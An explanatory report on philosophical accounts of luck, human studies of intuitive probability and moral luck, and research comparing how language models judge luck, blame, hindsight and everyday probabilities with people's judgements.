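# Luck and Intuitive Probability in AI Systems

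## What do luck, chance and intuitive probability mean?

Luck is a good or bad outcome that matters to someone and that, depending on the philosophical account, was improbable, was beyond that person's control or could easily have not happened. Intuitive probability is the ability to judge how likely something is, and to act on that judgement, without explicit calculation. People often put a promotion or a car crash down to luck, and they decide whether to carry an umbrella without working out a percentage. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, now answer questions about luck and odds and make decisions whose results depend on chance.

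A drunk driver who gets home safely is a standard example of luck. *Is the folk concept of luck normative?* (Attie-Picker, 2019) describes someone who gets drunk at a friend's party, drives home against everyone's advice and sleeps well. Most people would call this driver lucky, but it is not obvious why. Most drunk drives end without a crash, so the safe arrival was not improbable. The driver also had some control over the car, though less than a sober person would have had. A second guest, just as drunk, hits a passerby on the drive home and spends the night in jail. Calling this guest "unlucky" seems wrong, although both drivers did the same thing.

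Luck also differs from chance. Nautilus' *The Deceptions of Luck* treats chance as a feature of the physical world, as in the UK National Lottery, where any of the 45,057,474 possible tickets may come up. Luck adds a value to the result, because the draw is good for somebody. Most philosophers build this into their definitions as a "significance condition", so an explosion at the far end of the galaxy isn't bad luck if it affects nobody.

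### Three accounts of luck

On the probability account, an event that matters to someone is lucky if it was unlikely beforehand. A lottery win fits easily. The account also explains why luck comes in degrees. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a formula for this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* reproduces:

luck = S × (1 − P(E))

Here, S is how much the event E matters to the person, and P(E) is the probability of E. Winning $1,000 on a coin toss scores 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. Winning the same sum with a one-in-a-thousand ticket scores 999, which agrees with the common view that the ticket holder was luckier.

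However, some lucky events are likely. Suppose billions of mercenaries are hunting one fugitive, who fights so well that any single attempt will almost certainly fail. One of them eventually kills the fugitive by a fluke. The death was bad luck, but with so many attempts it was almost inevitable. Even a thousand independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a better than 99.99% chance that at least one succeeds. It's also unclear whose probability counts. If a bullet misses a woman's head by centimetres and she never notices, she was lucky, even though she had no evidence of danger. So luck can't simply be whatever surprises the person it happens to.

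Rachel McKinnon applies the probability account to a series of events instead of a single one. A basketball player who makes 90% of free throws in the long run would expect to make 90 out of 100. If the player makes 96, McKinnon would attribute the extra six to good luck, but nobody can say which six shots were lucky. Any learner who sees only results is likewise unable to tell which of them were due to luck.

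The lack-of-control account drops probability and counts an event as lucky for someone if it matters to them and was beyond their control. A correct guess at a coin toss therefore counts as luck, even though the odds were even. Philosophers who write about moral luck, a difference in blame or praise that rests on something the person did not control, have usually assumed this account. Its best-known problem is the sunrise, which matters a great deal and is beyond anyone's control, yet nobody is lucky each morning that it happens. Wayne Riggs answered by excluding events that people successfully exploit, as they exploit the sunrise when they plan their day around daylight.

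Jennifer Lackey also objects to the account, using an example of an event that she argues is both lucky and under someone's control. A demolition worker presses a button to blow up a warehouse. A mouse has chewed through the wires, but the current is restored by accident and the warehouse explodes as planned. E. J. Coffman thinks Lackey confuses being lucky to have the chance to do something with being lucky to succeed at it. A lifeguard who turns up early by accident is lucky to be in a position to save a drowning swimmer, but if the lifeguard is competent, the rescue itself is not luck.

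On the modal account, an event is lucky if it happened but could easily have not happened. More precisely, it doesn't happen in many "close possible worlds", which are situations that differ only slightly from the actual one and share its relevant starting conditions. Duncan Pritchard developed this view, and Pritchard (2015) defends it against rivals, including the lack-of-control account. It seems to give the most natural reading of the drunk driver case. If a pedestrian had stepped off the kerb two seconds earlier, there would have been a disaster, and on Pritchard's version an escape is luckier when a smaller change would have prevented it.

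It is harder to say how many close worlds must turn out differently for an event to count as lucky. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, also survives in most close worlds, yet is plainly lucky. Neil Levy therefore requires a smaller share of close worlds to differ when the stakes are higher. Coffman objects that air passengers would then be lucky every time they land, since a crash is always possible and the stakes are extremely high. Lackey also offers a counterexample, in which one person buries treasure at a spot and another, for unrelated reasons, digs there to put in a plant. If each was bound to choose that spot, the discovery could not easily have failed, yet it seems like pure luck. Pritchard and Levy reply that the finder was fortunate but not, strictly speaking, lucky, which preserves the theory but departs somewhat from ordinary English.

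The three accounts agree in most everyday cases, because an outcome that nobody controls also tends to be fragile and hard to predict. An experimenter has to vary one feature and hold the others constant to find out which one someone is responding to.

### How people use the word

Experiments of this kind have mostly made luck harder to define. Hales and Johnson (2015), in *Luck Attributions and Cognitive Bias*, wrote eight scenarios, each in a positive and a negative version, and placed the critical event at the beginning, middle or end. Participants rated events as luckier when the wording was positive. A bad event also seemed more unlucky the closer it came to the end of the story. Hales reports in *The unreality of luck* that participants counted events as lucky 83% of the time in the positive versions and 29% in the negative ones. In one scenario, Tara Cooper either hits five of six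 lottery numbers or misses one of six. Nearly everyone called her lucky in the first version and unlucky in the second, though both describe the same result.

Hales and Johnson suggest that luck may be a cognitive illusion, a device for telling stories about success and failure, but their data don't require that conclusion. "Hit five" invites a comparison with the usual losing ticket and "missed one" a comparison with the jackpot, and Cooper did well by the first standard and narrowly failed by the second. Hales also cites an older experiment in which 84% of physicians preferred surgery when they read survival rates, but only half did when they read the equivalent death rates. The wording changed the physicians' preferences, but it doesn't follow that mortality is an illusion, and the same reasoning applies to luck.

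A later pair of studies by Hales and Johnson found that optimists were more likely than pessimists to call people lucky in ambiguous cases, such as that of Tsutomu Yamaguchi, who survived both atomic bombs in 1945. Hill, in *Does folk disagreement about ambiguous lucky cases warrant an error theory?*, points out that participants largely agreed once the researchers split the stories into good and bad parts. They rated the good parts as lucky or somewhat lucky 97% of the time, and all of them rated the bad parts as unlucky or somewhat unlucky. Optimism predicted only how unlucky the bad parts seemed. Hill adds that people may differ because some think of chance as lack of control and others as a near miss. That would be a disagreement between theories of luck, not a reason to abandon all of them.

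Attie-Picker's experiments concern the second drunk driver. Attie-Picker hypothesizes that people attribute an outcome to luck more readily when its moral quality does not match that of the action that led to it. In one study, 408 participants read about a surgeon, a military commander or a lawyer who acted either negligently or with special care. The outcome was either a success or a failure, and whichever occurred had a 30% chance beforehand. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the outcome "was due to luck".

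| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent action | 4.44 | 2.16 |
| Careful action | 3.04 | 3.84 |

Participants attributed the negligent person's success to luck the most and the negligent person's failure the least, even though the probabilities were equal. If their judgements simply tracked improbability, the four ratings would have been similar. The pattern held after controlling for how probable, how fragile and how far outside the person's control participants thought the outcome was, although judgements of control and fragility had effects of their own. It did not reach significance in the commander story. Only one of the four ratings was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly leaned against luck as the explanation.

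The negligent and careful versions may have differed in some way unrelated to morality, so Attie-Picker gave everyone the same story and compared participants by their own moral views. In the story, a university president must decide whether to cancel a controversial speaker. When the president let the talk go ahead and it turned out well, participants who thought this was the wrong decision attributed the success to luck more (4.44 on average) than those who agreed with it (3.24). Ordinary talk of luck therefore involves a moral judgement that none of the three accounts includes.

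Children seem to acquire the idea of luck in stages. Woolley and Kelley (2020), in *When Something Like a Ladybug Lands on You*, interviewed 103 children aged 4 to 10. The youngest appeared to treat luck as just a good outcome. Older children paid more attention to whether the outcome was unexpected, and many equated luck with chance. Belief in luck was tentative at 4 and full at 6, then weakened, and many children were sceptical by 10. Woolley and Kelley also found that adults mostly use "lucky" to describe good outcomes. A child who learned the word only from how adults use it would have little reason to connect it with probability.

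### Intuitive probability in people

Children have a sense of probability long before they learn the word. *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2021) reviews experiments with infants in the first two years of life. In a typical experiment, an experimenter draws several balls, mostly red, from an opaque box without looking, and then reveals what is in the box. Infants look longer at things they don't expect, and those of about eight months look longer when the box turns out to hold mostly white balls. At 11 months, they ignore balls that are stuck in place and can't be drawn. In another experiment, researchers drew one lollipop from each of two jars with different mixtures of pink and black and let infants choose between the jars' lollipops. The infants' choices followed the proportion of each color in the jars, not the number of each color.

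Experiments have produced mixed results on whether young children can choose by proportion. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, 17 of 34 infants and 18 of 34 preschoolers picked the sample from the more favourable population, about what guessing would produce. The infants also failed a simpler baseline task, so the set-up may explain their result. The preschoolers passed the baseline, which makes their failure harder to attribute to the set-up. The evidence that infants are surprised by unlikely samples is stronger than the evidence that they can choose by proportion.

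Research on adults once looked equally contradictory. In 1967 a well-known review concluded that probability theory was a good first model of human inference. A few years later Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to document systematic errors. Schulze and Hertwig trace much of the conflict to how people receive the information. Adults in the later experiments usually read a description, whereas infants and animals see samples.

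*Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* (Schulze and Hertwig, 2022) tested the idea on 100 adults and 100 children aged 8 to 11. Some of the problems called for Bayes's rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In a typical problem of this kind, with numbers chosen here for illustration, one person in 100 has a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. How likely is someone with a positive result to be ill? Many people answer about 80%. The problem is easier when it is put in terms of numbers of people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, while 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. The answer is therefore 8 out of 107, or about 7%.

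Adults who read problems stated as probabilities solved 18% of the Bayesian ones, while adults who also watched an experimenter deal out one card for each case solved 79%. The rates for children were 3% and 53%, so children with cards did better than adults with text alone. Experience alone may not explain these gains. The cards stayed on the table in sorted groups and participants could give their answers as counts, so some may have been counting rather than judging by feel.

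The conjunction fallacy, one of three classic errors that are common in work on chance, is the judgement that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active former student, and rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller". If 5 in every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 can be feminist bank tellers. Someone who gives 10% for "bank teller and feminist" and 5% for "bank teller" therefore lacks coherence, which means that their judgements do not agree with one another under the rules of probability. In the card experiment, adults avoided the fallacy in 48% of the written problems and 95% of those with cards.

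The gambler's fallacy is the belief that independent chance events must soon balance out, so that a win is due after losses. If a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, someone who gives tails a 70% chance on the next toss commits the fallacy, because the chance is still 50%. People are misled because six heads in a row is rare, with a chance of 1 in 64, but five of those heads have already happened and only the last toss is uncertain.

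The hot-hand fallacy is the opposite belief, that a streak of independent chance events will continue. A European roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 37, so red has a 48.6% chance on every spin, whatever came before. A player who has won four bets on red and now puts the chance of a fifth win at 60% has made this mistake. The name comes from basketball, where the belief need not be a fallacy, because a shooter's confidence or fatigue can carry over from one shot to the next.

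### Probability inside a language model

A language model works with probabilities at every step, but they are probabilities of text. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

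A random number generator then picks one token according to these probabilities, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the text so far is "The coin landed on" and the only plausible next tokens are "heads", with a score of 2, and "tails", with a score of 1. The probability of "heads" is 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it approaches 100%.

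These numbers are the probabilities the model gives to words, not its estimates of how the coin will land. The same model might well write that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, even if it gives the word "heads" a different probability. An experimenter who asks for a thousand coin flips measures the word probabilities.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If "heads" follows in a fraction q of cases and the model gives it probability p, the average penalty is

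−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = q. Training therefore pushes a base model to match the frequencies of its text. This is a kind of learning from experienced frequencies, though what the model experiences is writing about coins, and writers may prefer heads.

Instruction tuning is further training that makes a base model follow requests and hold conversations. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then usually reward the answers people prefer. This changes the aim from matching frequencies to producing a good reply. If "heads" and "tails" are equally acceptable answers to a request for a coin flip, a model that always answers "heads" earns as much reward as one that varies its answer.

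Reasoning training rewards a model for correct answers that it reaches after writing out intermediate steps. In this report, a model with this training is a reasoning model, and an instruction-tuned model without it is a conversational model. The steps matter for probability because the model reads each one when it computes the next. In the disease problem above, a reasoning model can write down the 8 true positives and the 99 false ones, then divide 8 by the total. A model that must answer at once has to reach 7% within the computation for one or two tokens.

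### Four abilities that can come apart

The question of whether an AI system "understands luck" is too broad to test because it covers at least four abilities: talking about luck, calculating odds, judging odds without calculation, and acting on them. People can have some of these abilities without the others, and there is no strong reason to expect that a language model with one will have the rest.

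Talking about luck means using the word as people do, which includes being reluctant to call a negligent surgeon unlucky. The four-year-olds Woolley and Kelley studied already used the word but had not yet connected it to chance. A language model learns the word from a huge amount of human writing, so its fluent talk about luck is weak evidence that it can estimate probabilities.

Calculating odds means applying rules to stated numbers. Most adults did this badly in Schulze and Hertwig's written problems, and writing out the steps should help a model here more than anywhere else. But a correct calculation does not show intuition, and the rules give no answer without numbers, as when a user asks how likely a new restaurant is to survive its first year.

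That restaurant question calls for judgement without calculation. The distinction is fairly clear in people, since an infant watching ping-pong balls is not doing sums, but it is harder to draw in a language model, where everything is computation of some sort. A workable test is to ask the model for an answer with no written steps and check whether the answer is any good. By that definition, a model may well have intuitive probability, regardless of what it feels, if anything, and experiments can test for it.

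Acting on the odds is different from knowing them. One standard for such decisions is expected value, the average payoff of an option when each outcome is weighted by its probability. Hales retells a pair of questions by Kahneman and Tversky. One offers a gamble with a 10% chance to win $95 and a 90% chance to lose $5. The other offers a $5 lottery ticket with a 10% chance to win $100. Both have an expected value of 0.1 × $95 − 0.9 × $5 = $5, and both leave the person either $95 richer or $5 poorer. Far more people accept the ticket than the gamble, even though both questions state the odds. A language model could show the same gap between knowledge and action when it works as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, often with tools. It may write that a bet loses money on average and then place the bet, because the explanation and the bet are separate pieces of output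 and next-token prediction doesn't force them to agree.

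## Can language models judge who was lucky and who was to blame?

A brief search found no study that directly tests whether language models use "lucky" and "unlucky" as people do, though such a test would be easy to design. An experimenter could give a model Attie-Picker's stories, in which a careful or negligent surgeon succeeds or fails at the same odds, and compare its ratings with the human ones. Human ratings are consistent enough to serve as a standard, since *Emotion in good luck and bad luck* (2011) reports that people agree on which situations count as good or bad luck.

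Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, came closest. They told three open models about people who had succeeded or failed at something, such as winning a national maths competition, and offered four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. From the probability p that a model gave to each explanation, they calculated

score = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

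A positive score means the model favoured causes within the person. The smallest model, Aya-Expanse-8B, explained both successes and failures mostly by difficulty and luck. Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort, although Qwen also attributed many failures to luck. The scores varied with the gender, nationality, race or religion that a person's name suggested.

These prompts contain almost no information about the role of chance. For example, they state that Amina failed her programming class, but not how hard the class was or how narrowly she failed. Raj and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison, and they acknowledge that there is no correct explanation to check the models' answers against. The score also adds luck to difficulty, so it can change even if a model's use of luck as an explanation stays the same.

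There is better evidence on the related question of how models blame or excuse people. Several researchers have tested this, and in one set of experiments the people being judged did the same thing but with different results.

### Moral luck and hindsight

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made moral luck a topic in philosophy with a pair of essays in 1976. Most people believe that we deserve blame only for what we control. They also believe that, of Attie-Picker's two drunk drivers, the one who hits a passerby deserves more blame. The problem is that these beliefs conflict, because only luck separates the drivers.

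Nagel called this resultant luck, because it is luck in how an action turns out. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations people face. For example, someone who supported the Nazis in Germany might have led a harmless life if an employer had sent them abroad in 1929. Constitutive luck is luck in a person's character and abilities, which depend partly on genes and upbringing. Susan Wolf later proposed, as a compromise, that outsiders should blame the drivers equally but that the one who hit somebody should feel worse and accept more of the blame.

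Philosophers mainly ask whether the extra blame is justified, while psychologists ask where it comes from. People may blame the driver for the outcome itself. This would be outcome bias, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Or the crash may change what people believe about the drive. They come to think that an accident was likely all along, conclude that the driver should have seen it coming, and blame the driver for negligence. This would be hindsight bias, judging an event to have been more predictable once its outcome is known. Someone who makes this mistake may sincerely believe that equal fault deserves equal blame.

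It can be rational to change an estimate of risk after learning the outcome. Suppose an observer thinks the risk of a crash was either 10% or 50%, with both equally likely, for an overall estimate of 30%. By Bayes's rule, news of a crash should raise the estimate to 43%, and news of a safe arrival should lower it to 24%. Hindsight bias is a shift larger than the evidence supports. An experimenter who finds that people's estimates rise after a bad outcome therefore needs to know how unsure they were beforehand to tell whether they are biased.

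Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń published experiments in 2023 that help separate the two explanations. They asked participants about both risk and blame, and showed some participants one outcome and others both. Participants who see both outcomes can tell that the risk was the same, so they should still blame the unlucky person more only if the outcome itself affects blame. If hindsight causes the difference, it should mostly disappear.

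### Almeida and colleagues' replication

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the same material to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. These were leading conversational models at the time but are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical. The researchers requested 100 responses from each model and told it to reply with numbers and not explain its reasoning, so the answers come fairly close to judgement without calculation.

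One experiment had a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees only one version of the story. Participants read about a risky act and estimated how likely a bad outcome was. They then learned that the outcome was either bad or neutral, and gave six ratings:

- the objective probability of the bad outcome;
- its subjective probability, meaning how far the person had reason to expect it;
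- recklessness;
- negligence;
- blame;
- deserved punishment.

The two groups of people gave similar estimates before they knew the outcome. Afterwards, those who had read about the bad outcome gave higher ratings for everything except recklessness, where the original study found no significant difference. Almeida and colleagues express these differences as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. The largest human effect was 0.83.

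In GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, all six ratings rose after a bad outcome, with effect sizes between 1.43 and 5.97. Llama 2's estimates also differed slightly before the outcome (d = 0.60). Both groups of responses were about the same text at that point, so the difference must come from chance or the loss of unusable answers. It gives some idea of how noisy the data were.

The effects were larger for the models partly because their answers varied less, so an effect seven times as large doesn't mean that outcomes changed their ratings seven times as much. A hundred responses from one model are repeated draws from the same system, and they tend to agree with one another more than a hundred people do. The average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so a one-point difference in ratings gives a d of 1.14 for models and 0.62 for people. The spread also depends on the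 temperature, which the researchers set after a few trial runs. The difference in average spread would less than double d, so it probably doesn't account for the largest effects, although the answers to some questions may have varied much less than the average.

Gemini Pro was an exception. Its two probability ratings rose significantly after a bad outcome, but its ratings of recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment did not. However, it gave only 28 valid answers out of 100, compared with 99 for GPT-4, 77 for Claude 2.1 and 54 for Llama 2, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that it was not answering the questions properly.

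The other experiment had a within-subjects design, in which every participant sees both outcomes before giving any ratings. This makes it obvious that the act was the same. People's ratings of risk, recklessness and negligence then differed only slightly between the two cases, with effects of at most 0.26. Blame and punishment differed more. The models split up:

| | One outcome shown | Both shown: risk, recklessness and negligence | Both shown: blame and punishment |
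|---|---|---|---|
| People | Differences up to d = 0.83 | Small differences | Larger differences |
| GPT-4 | Very large differences | No significant differences | Much higher after harm |
| Claude 2.1 | Very large differences | Large differences, except in objective probability | Much higher after harm |
| Llama 2 | Very large differences | Mostly larger than with one outcome | Much higher after harm |
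| Gemini Pro | Differences in the two probability ratings only | No significant differences | No significant differences |

GPT-4's results fit moral luck best. The model rated the two people as equally negligent but still assigned more blame to the one whose act caused harm, so hindsight cannot explain the extra blame. When GPT-4 saw a single outcome, its risk ratings also changed, so hindsight may have added to the effect. People show a milder version of the same pattern. GPT-4's equal risk ratings are limited evidence, though, because it put the objective probability at exactly 50% in all 99 valid trials, which looks more like a default answer than an estimate.

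Claude 2.1 was less consistent. Seeing both outcomes cut the effect on its negligence ratings from 5.77 to 1.73, which is still very large, but raised the effect on blame from 4.47 to 6.37. Llama 2 moved further from people when it saw both outcomes, with effects between 3.32 and 6.01 on every measure except subjective probability. Putting the two cases side by side partly corrects hindsight bias in people. It worked for GPT-4, partly for Claude 2.1 and not for Llama 2, so a technique that corrects human judgement may not transfer to a model.

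### What newer models do

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested hindsight in much more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The experiment used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, it learned that one of them had happened and had to estimate its probability again from the situation alone, setting the news aside. Jhang measured hindsight as the average change:

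b = ½ × [(H₁ − F₁) + (H₂ − F₂)]

F is the foresight estimate and H is the hindsight estimate for outcomes 1 and 2. If a model estimates 70% and 30% in foresight and 75% and 35% in hindsight, b is 5 percentage points. Each outcome seems more predictable once it has happened, which is hindsight bias.

For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, b was slightly negative, meaning that they rated outcomes as a little *less* predictable after learning of them. They may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause and notes that these publicly available situations may have been in the models' training data. The results also varied with the prompt. When Jhang dropped the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates rose by 3.93 points and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, on its higher setting, rose by 0.85. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash, on that same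 setting, for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its hindsight measure by about 4.5 points. All of these changes are below the 5 points that Jhang had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

This contrasts clearly with the older models, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Jhang's situations involve no judgement of fault, and the main test explicitly tells the model to ignore the outcome. GPT-4 blamed people for bad outcomes even when it rated the risks as equal, so a model could have no hindsight bias and still show moral luck. Jhang's experiments do not test whether the newest models show moral luck.

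A model that judges real events may also know the outcome without being told. *HindsightBench* (2026) examines this in tasks such as forming an investment view as of September 2008. A model trained on later text can draw on what it learned about the financial crisis, and earlier work found that models keep such an advantage even when researchers remove company names. This leak of information differs from hindsight bias, which is an error in weighing information. An experimenter can hide the outcome of an invented story, but someone who asks a model whether a banker in 2008 was reckless can't hide what happened next.

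In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) studied blame in newer models but did not vary outcomes. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without written reasoning. In each story, two patients need the same kidney. One has no history of harmful behaviour, while the other drank heavily, smoked, took drugs or ate badly. On a 5-point scale of how responsible the second patient was for the behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 and people 4.42.

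Models and people no longer agreed when they had to choose who should receive the kidney. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave it to Patient A. Reasoning models chose Patient A in 9.4% of responses and other models in 24.7%, and most configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every response. The models also rated deciding by Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a 7-point scale. Written reasoning led most of the models to judge Patient B more responsible, but did not make them more likely to act on that judgement.

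This could be morally defensible. Many ethicists think that past behaviour should not determine access to treatment, and a lottery gives both patients an equal chance. Hosseini and colleagues also found that the models' written reasoning usually acknowledged Patient B's responsibility before setting it aside for reasons of fairness. The result therefore shows a difference in values more than a failure to understand blame.

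In a part of the study that bears more closely on luck, some versions of the story stated that Patient B knew the risks, others that Patient B did not know but could easily have found out, and others that the information was out of reach. People's ratings hardly changed. The models assigned much less responsibility and fault when the patient had no access to the information, and about as little when somebody had misled the patient. Nagel might have counted living in a community where nobody knows the risks as circumstantial luck, and it affected the models' ratings more than people's.

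### Does agreement with people show a shared concept?

Researchers often compare models with people by correlating their average ratings. Among Almeida and colleagues' eight experiments, the correlations were highest in the one where both outcomes were visible, at 0.96 for GPT-4, 0.95 for Gemini Pro, 0.86 for Claude 2.1 and 0.82 for Llama 2. In that experiment, however, the outcome affected some models' negligence ratings but not others', and it had no significant effect on Gemini Pro's blame ratings.

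The scales may account for part of this, because some ratings ran from 0 to 100 and others from 1 to 7. The average standard deviations in this experiment were 7.19 for models and 9.99 for people. Those would be impossible if every answer were on a 7-point scale, so the averages evidently combine both scales. If the correlations do too, they are high partly because a probability of 50% is a bigger number than a blame rating of 5, and any respondent who used the scales correctly would appear to agree with people.

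Judgements can correlate meaningfully even when they are made on different bases. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues described pairs of contestants who try to lift a box. A contestant's force is their strength multiplied by their effort, and the pair succeeds if their combined force is enough to lift the box. Someone with a strength of 10 at half effort therefore contributes as much force as someone with a strength of 5 at full effort.

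When two contestants contributed equal force, people gave more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. If the pair failed, people put more blame on the stronger one, who had held back. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini treated the two about equally because their ratings mostly followed force. GPT-4's ratings still correlated with people's at 0.90 when the pair succeeded and 0.46 when it failed. Strength and effort often rise together with force, so judging by force often gives answers similar to people's.

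The difference matters for luck because strength is partly constitutive luck, whereas effort is more under a person's control. People discounted what the contestants had not chosen, and these models largely did not. People's ratings also depended on whether either contestant could have changed the result by trying more or less. Thinking about what could have happened is central to luck too, since *Emotion in good luck and bad luck* describes how people think "if only" when they call an event lucky or unlucky.

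Almeida and colleagues found something similar in an experiment on causal judgment. Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. Suzy is allowed in, but Billy has been told to stay away. If it takes two people to trigger the detector, both people and models rate Billy as more responsible for causing the alarm than if he had been allowed in. If one person is enough, Suzy would have set it off anyway, and people rate Billy as *less* causally responsible than if he had permission. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned the same way. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated Billy as more responsible when he broke the rule, which suggests they gave little weight to what would have happened without him.

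Language models can also make moral judgments similar to people's while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how five models and a group of people judged a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Both people and models generally thought better of the doctor who reported it. People rated this doctor's desire to help others about the same as the silent doctor's (a difference of −0.01 on a 6-point scale), while all five models rated it higher, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also suspected the whistleblower of more hostility towards colleagues, while the models' ratings of hostility showed little or no consistent change.

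The models' average character ratings in that study correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with those of one human sample, but each correlation was calculated from only four averages per group, one for each thing the doctor might do. Llama-3.1-8B appeared to agree with people, with a correlation of 0.92, even though it missed one of the main contrasts in the story and rated silence and going to the press almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

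If a model and a person share a concept, a change that matters to one should usually matter to the other. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this by rewording 30 moral scenarios, changing a few words in each to alter its meaning. People's and models' ratings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points on a scale from −4 to 4, GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1 70b's by 1.18.

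In one scenario about negligence, someone goes for a drink and leaves their children alone in a car on a hot day, for either two hours or two seconds. The shorter time removes nearly all the danger. People's average rating rose from −3.35 to −1.87, so they still disapproved but noticeably less. GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.65. A model whose ratings barely change is not judging negligence by risk, however closely it matches people on the original version. These models are old and fairly weak by current standards, and newer ones may well do better on the same items. The experiment still shows that the original correlations of up to 0.99 established little.

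Models can also respond too strongly to how somebody asks. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that retelling the same conflict from another person's point of view systematically changed whom models blamed. Narrators who criticised themselves received more blame, and attempts to justify themselves tended to backfire. Some of this may be reasonable, because a confession is evidence of fault. People might also react the same way.

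*Victim Blaming Bias in Traffic Accidents Using Large Language Models* (Oguz, 2025), a master's thesis on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, reports shifts that are harder to defend. It used 144 crash scenarios that differed in injury severity, driver behaviour, trip purpose and other factors. When asked who was primarily responsible, both models named the driver in every private trip, whether the injuries were minor or severe. For delivery drivers, they named the company 69% of the time. But when asked how to prevent such crashes, nearly 90% of the models' suggestions concerned the wider system rather than individual drivers. Because the models named only one party, the results don't measure how much blame they would assign, so they neither show nor rule out moral luck. Hosseini and colleagues found a subtler effect of the same kind. Models were much less willing to say that a patient was "at fault"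 for losing the kidney than that the patient was "responsible" for it, while people made little distinction between the two.

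## Do models' probability judgements match people's, and are they consistent?

A model needs sensible probabilities to judge whether a driver was reckless or a surgeon was lucky, because both judgements depend partly on how likely the outcome was. Its probabilities can match people's, be coherent, or be correct, and it can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. If it commits the conjunction fallacy, it agrees with many people but its probabilities are incoherent. Giving a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails is coherent but wrong.

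### Everyday inferences

Suppose there was an accident on the motorway. Traffic was probably worse than usual, but the police may have cleared the road quickly, or drivers may have heard the news and stayed away. Nobody can calculate how likely a traffic jam was, and there is no correct answer to check an estimate against.

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 such inferences, a set they call ProbCOPA. Each item pairs a premise, such as a drought in the region, with a possible effect, such as the crops dying or the water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item by moving a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely they thought the effect was.

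People's ratings of almost every item clustered around one value. They agreed most about effects that were very likely or very unlikely, and did not closely agree on a medium likelihood for any item. When new participants rated 30 of the items, their average ratings correlated with the original averages at 0.98.

The researchers then asked eight reasoning models each item 30 times. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the leading models of 2025. Models and people mostly agreed on effects that people considered very likely or very unlikely. But the models rarely answered near the middle of the scale, even when the typical human rating was there. GPT-5 avoided the middle less than the others.

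The models' answers also varied much less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every item. Raising the temperature did not fix this, because models often began to produce endless random text before their answers became as varied as people's. Telling the models to answer as different characters also had little effect. Pooling the answers of all eight models brought them closer to the human ratings, but two groups of people still resembled each other more than the pooled answers resembled people's.

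The models' lack of middle ratings seems more important than their lack of variety, since repeated answers from one model naturally vary less than answers from different people. Kamath and colleagues measured the mismatch by how far, on average, one set of ratings would have to move to match the other. If half of the people answer 70 and half answer 90, a model that always answers 80 matches their average but is still 10 points away by this measure. So part of the gap arises because a model answers more like one consistent person than like a crowd. The lack of variety can't explain why the models' typical answers differ from people's on the uncertain items.

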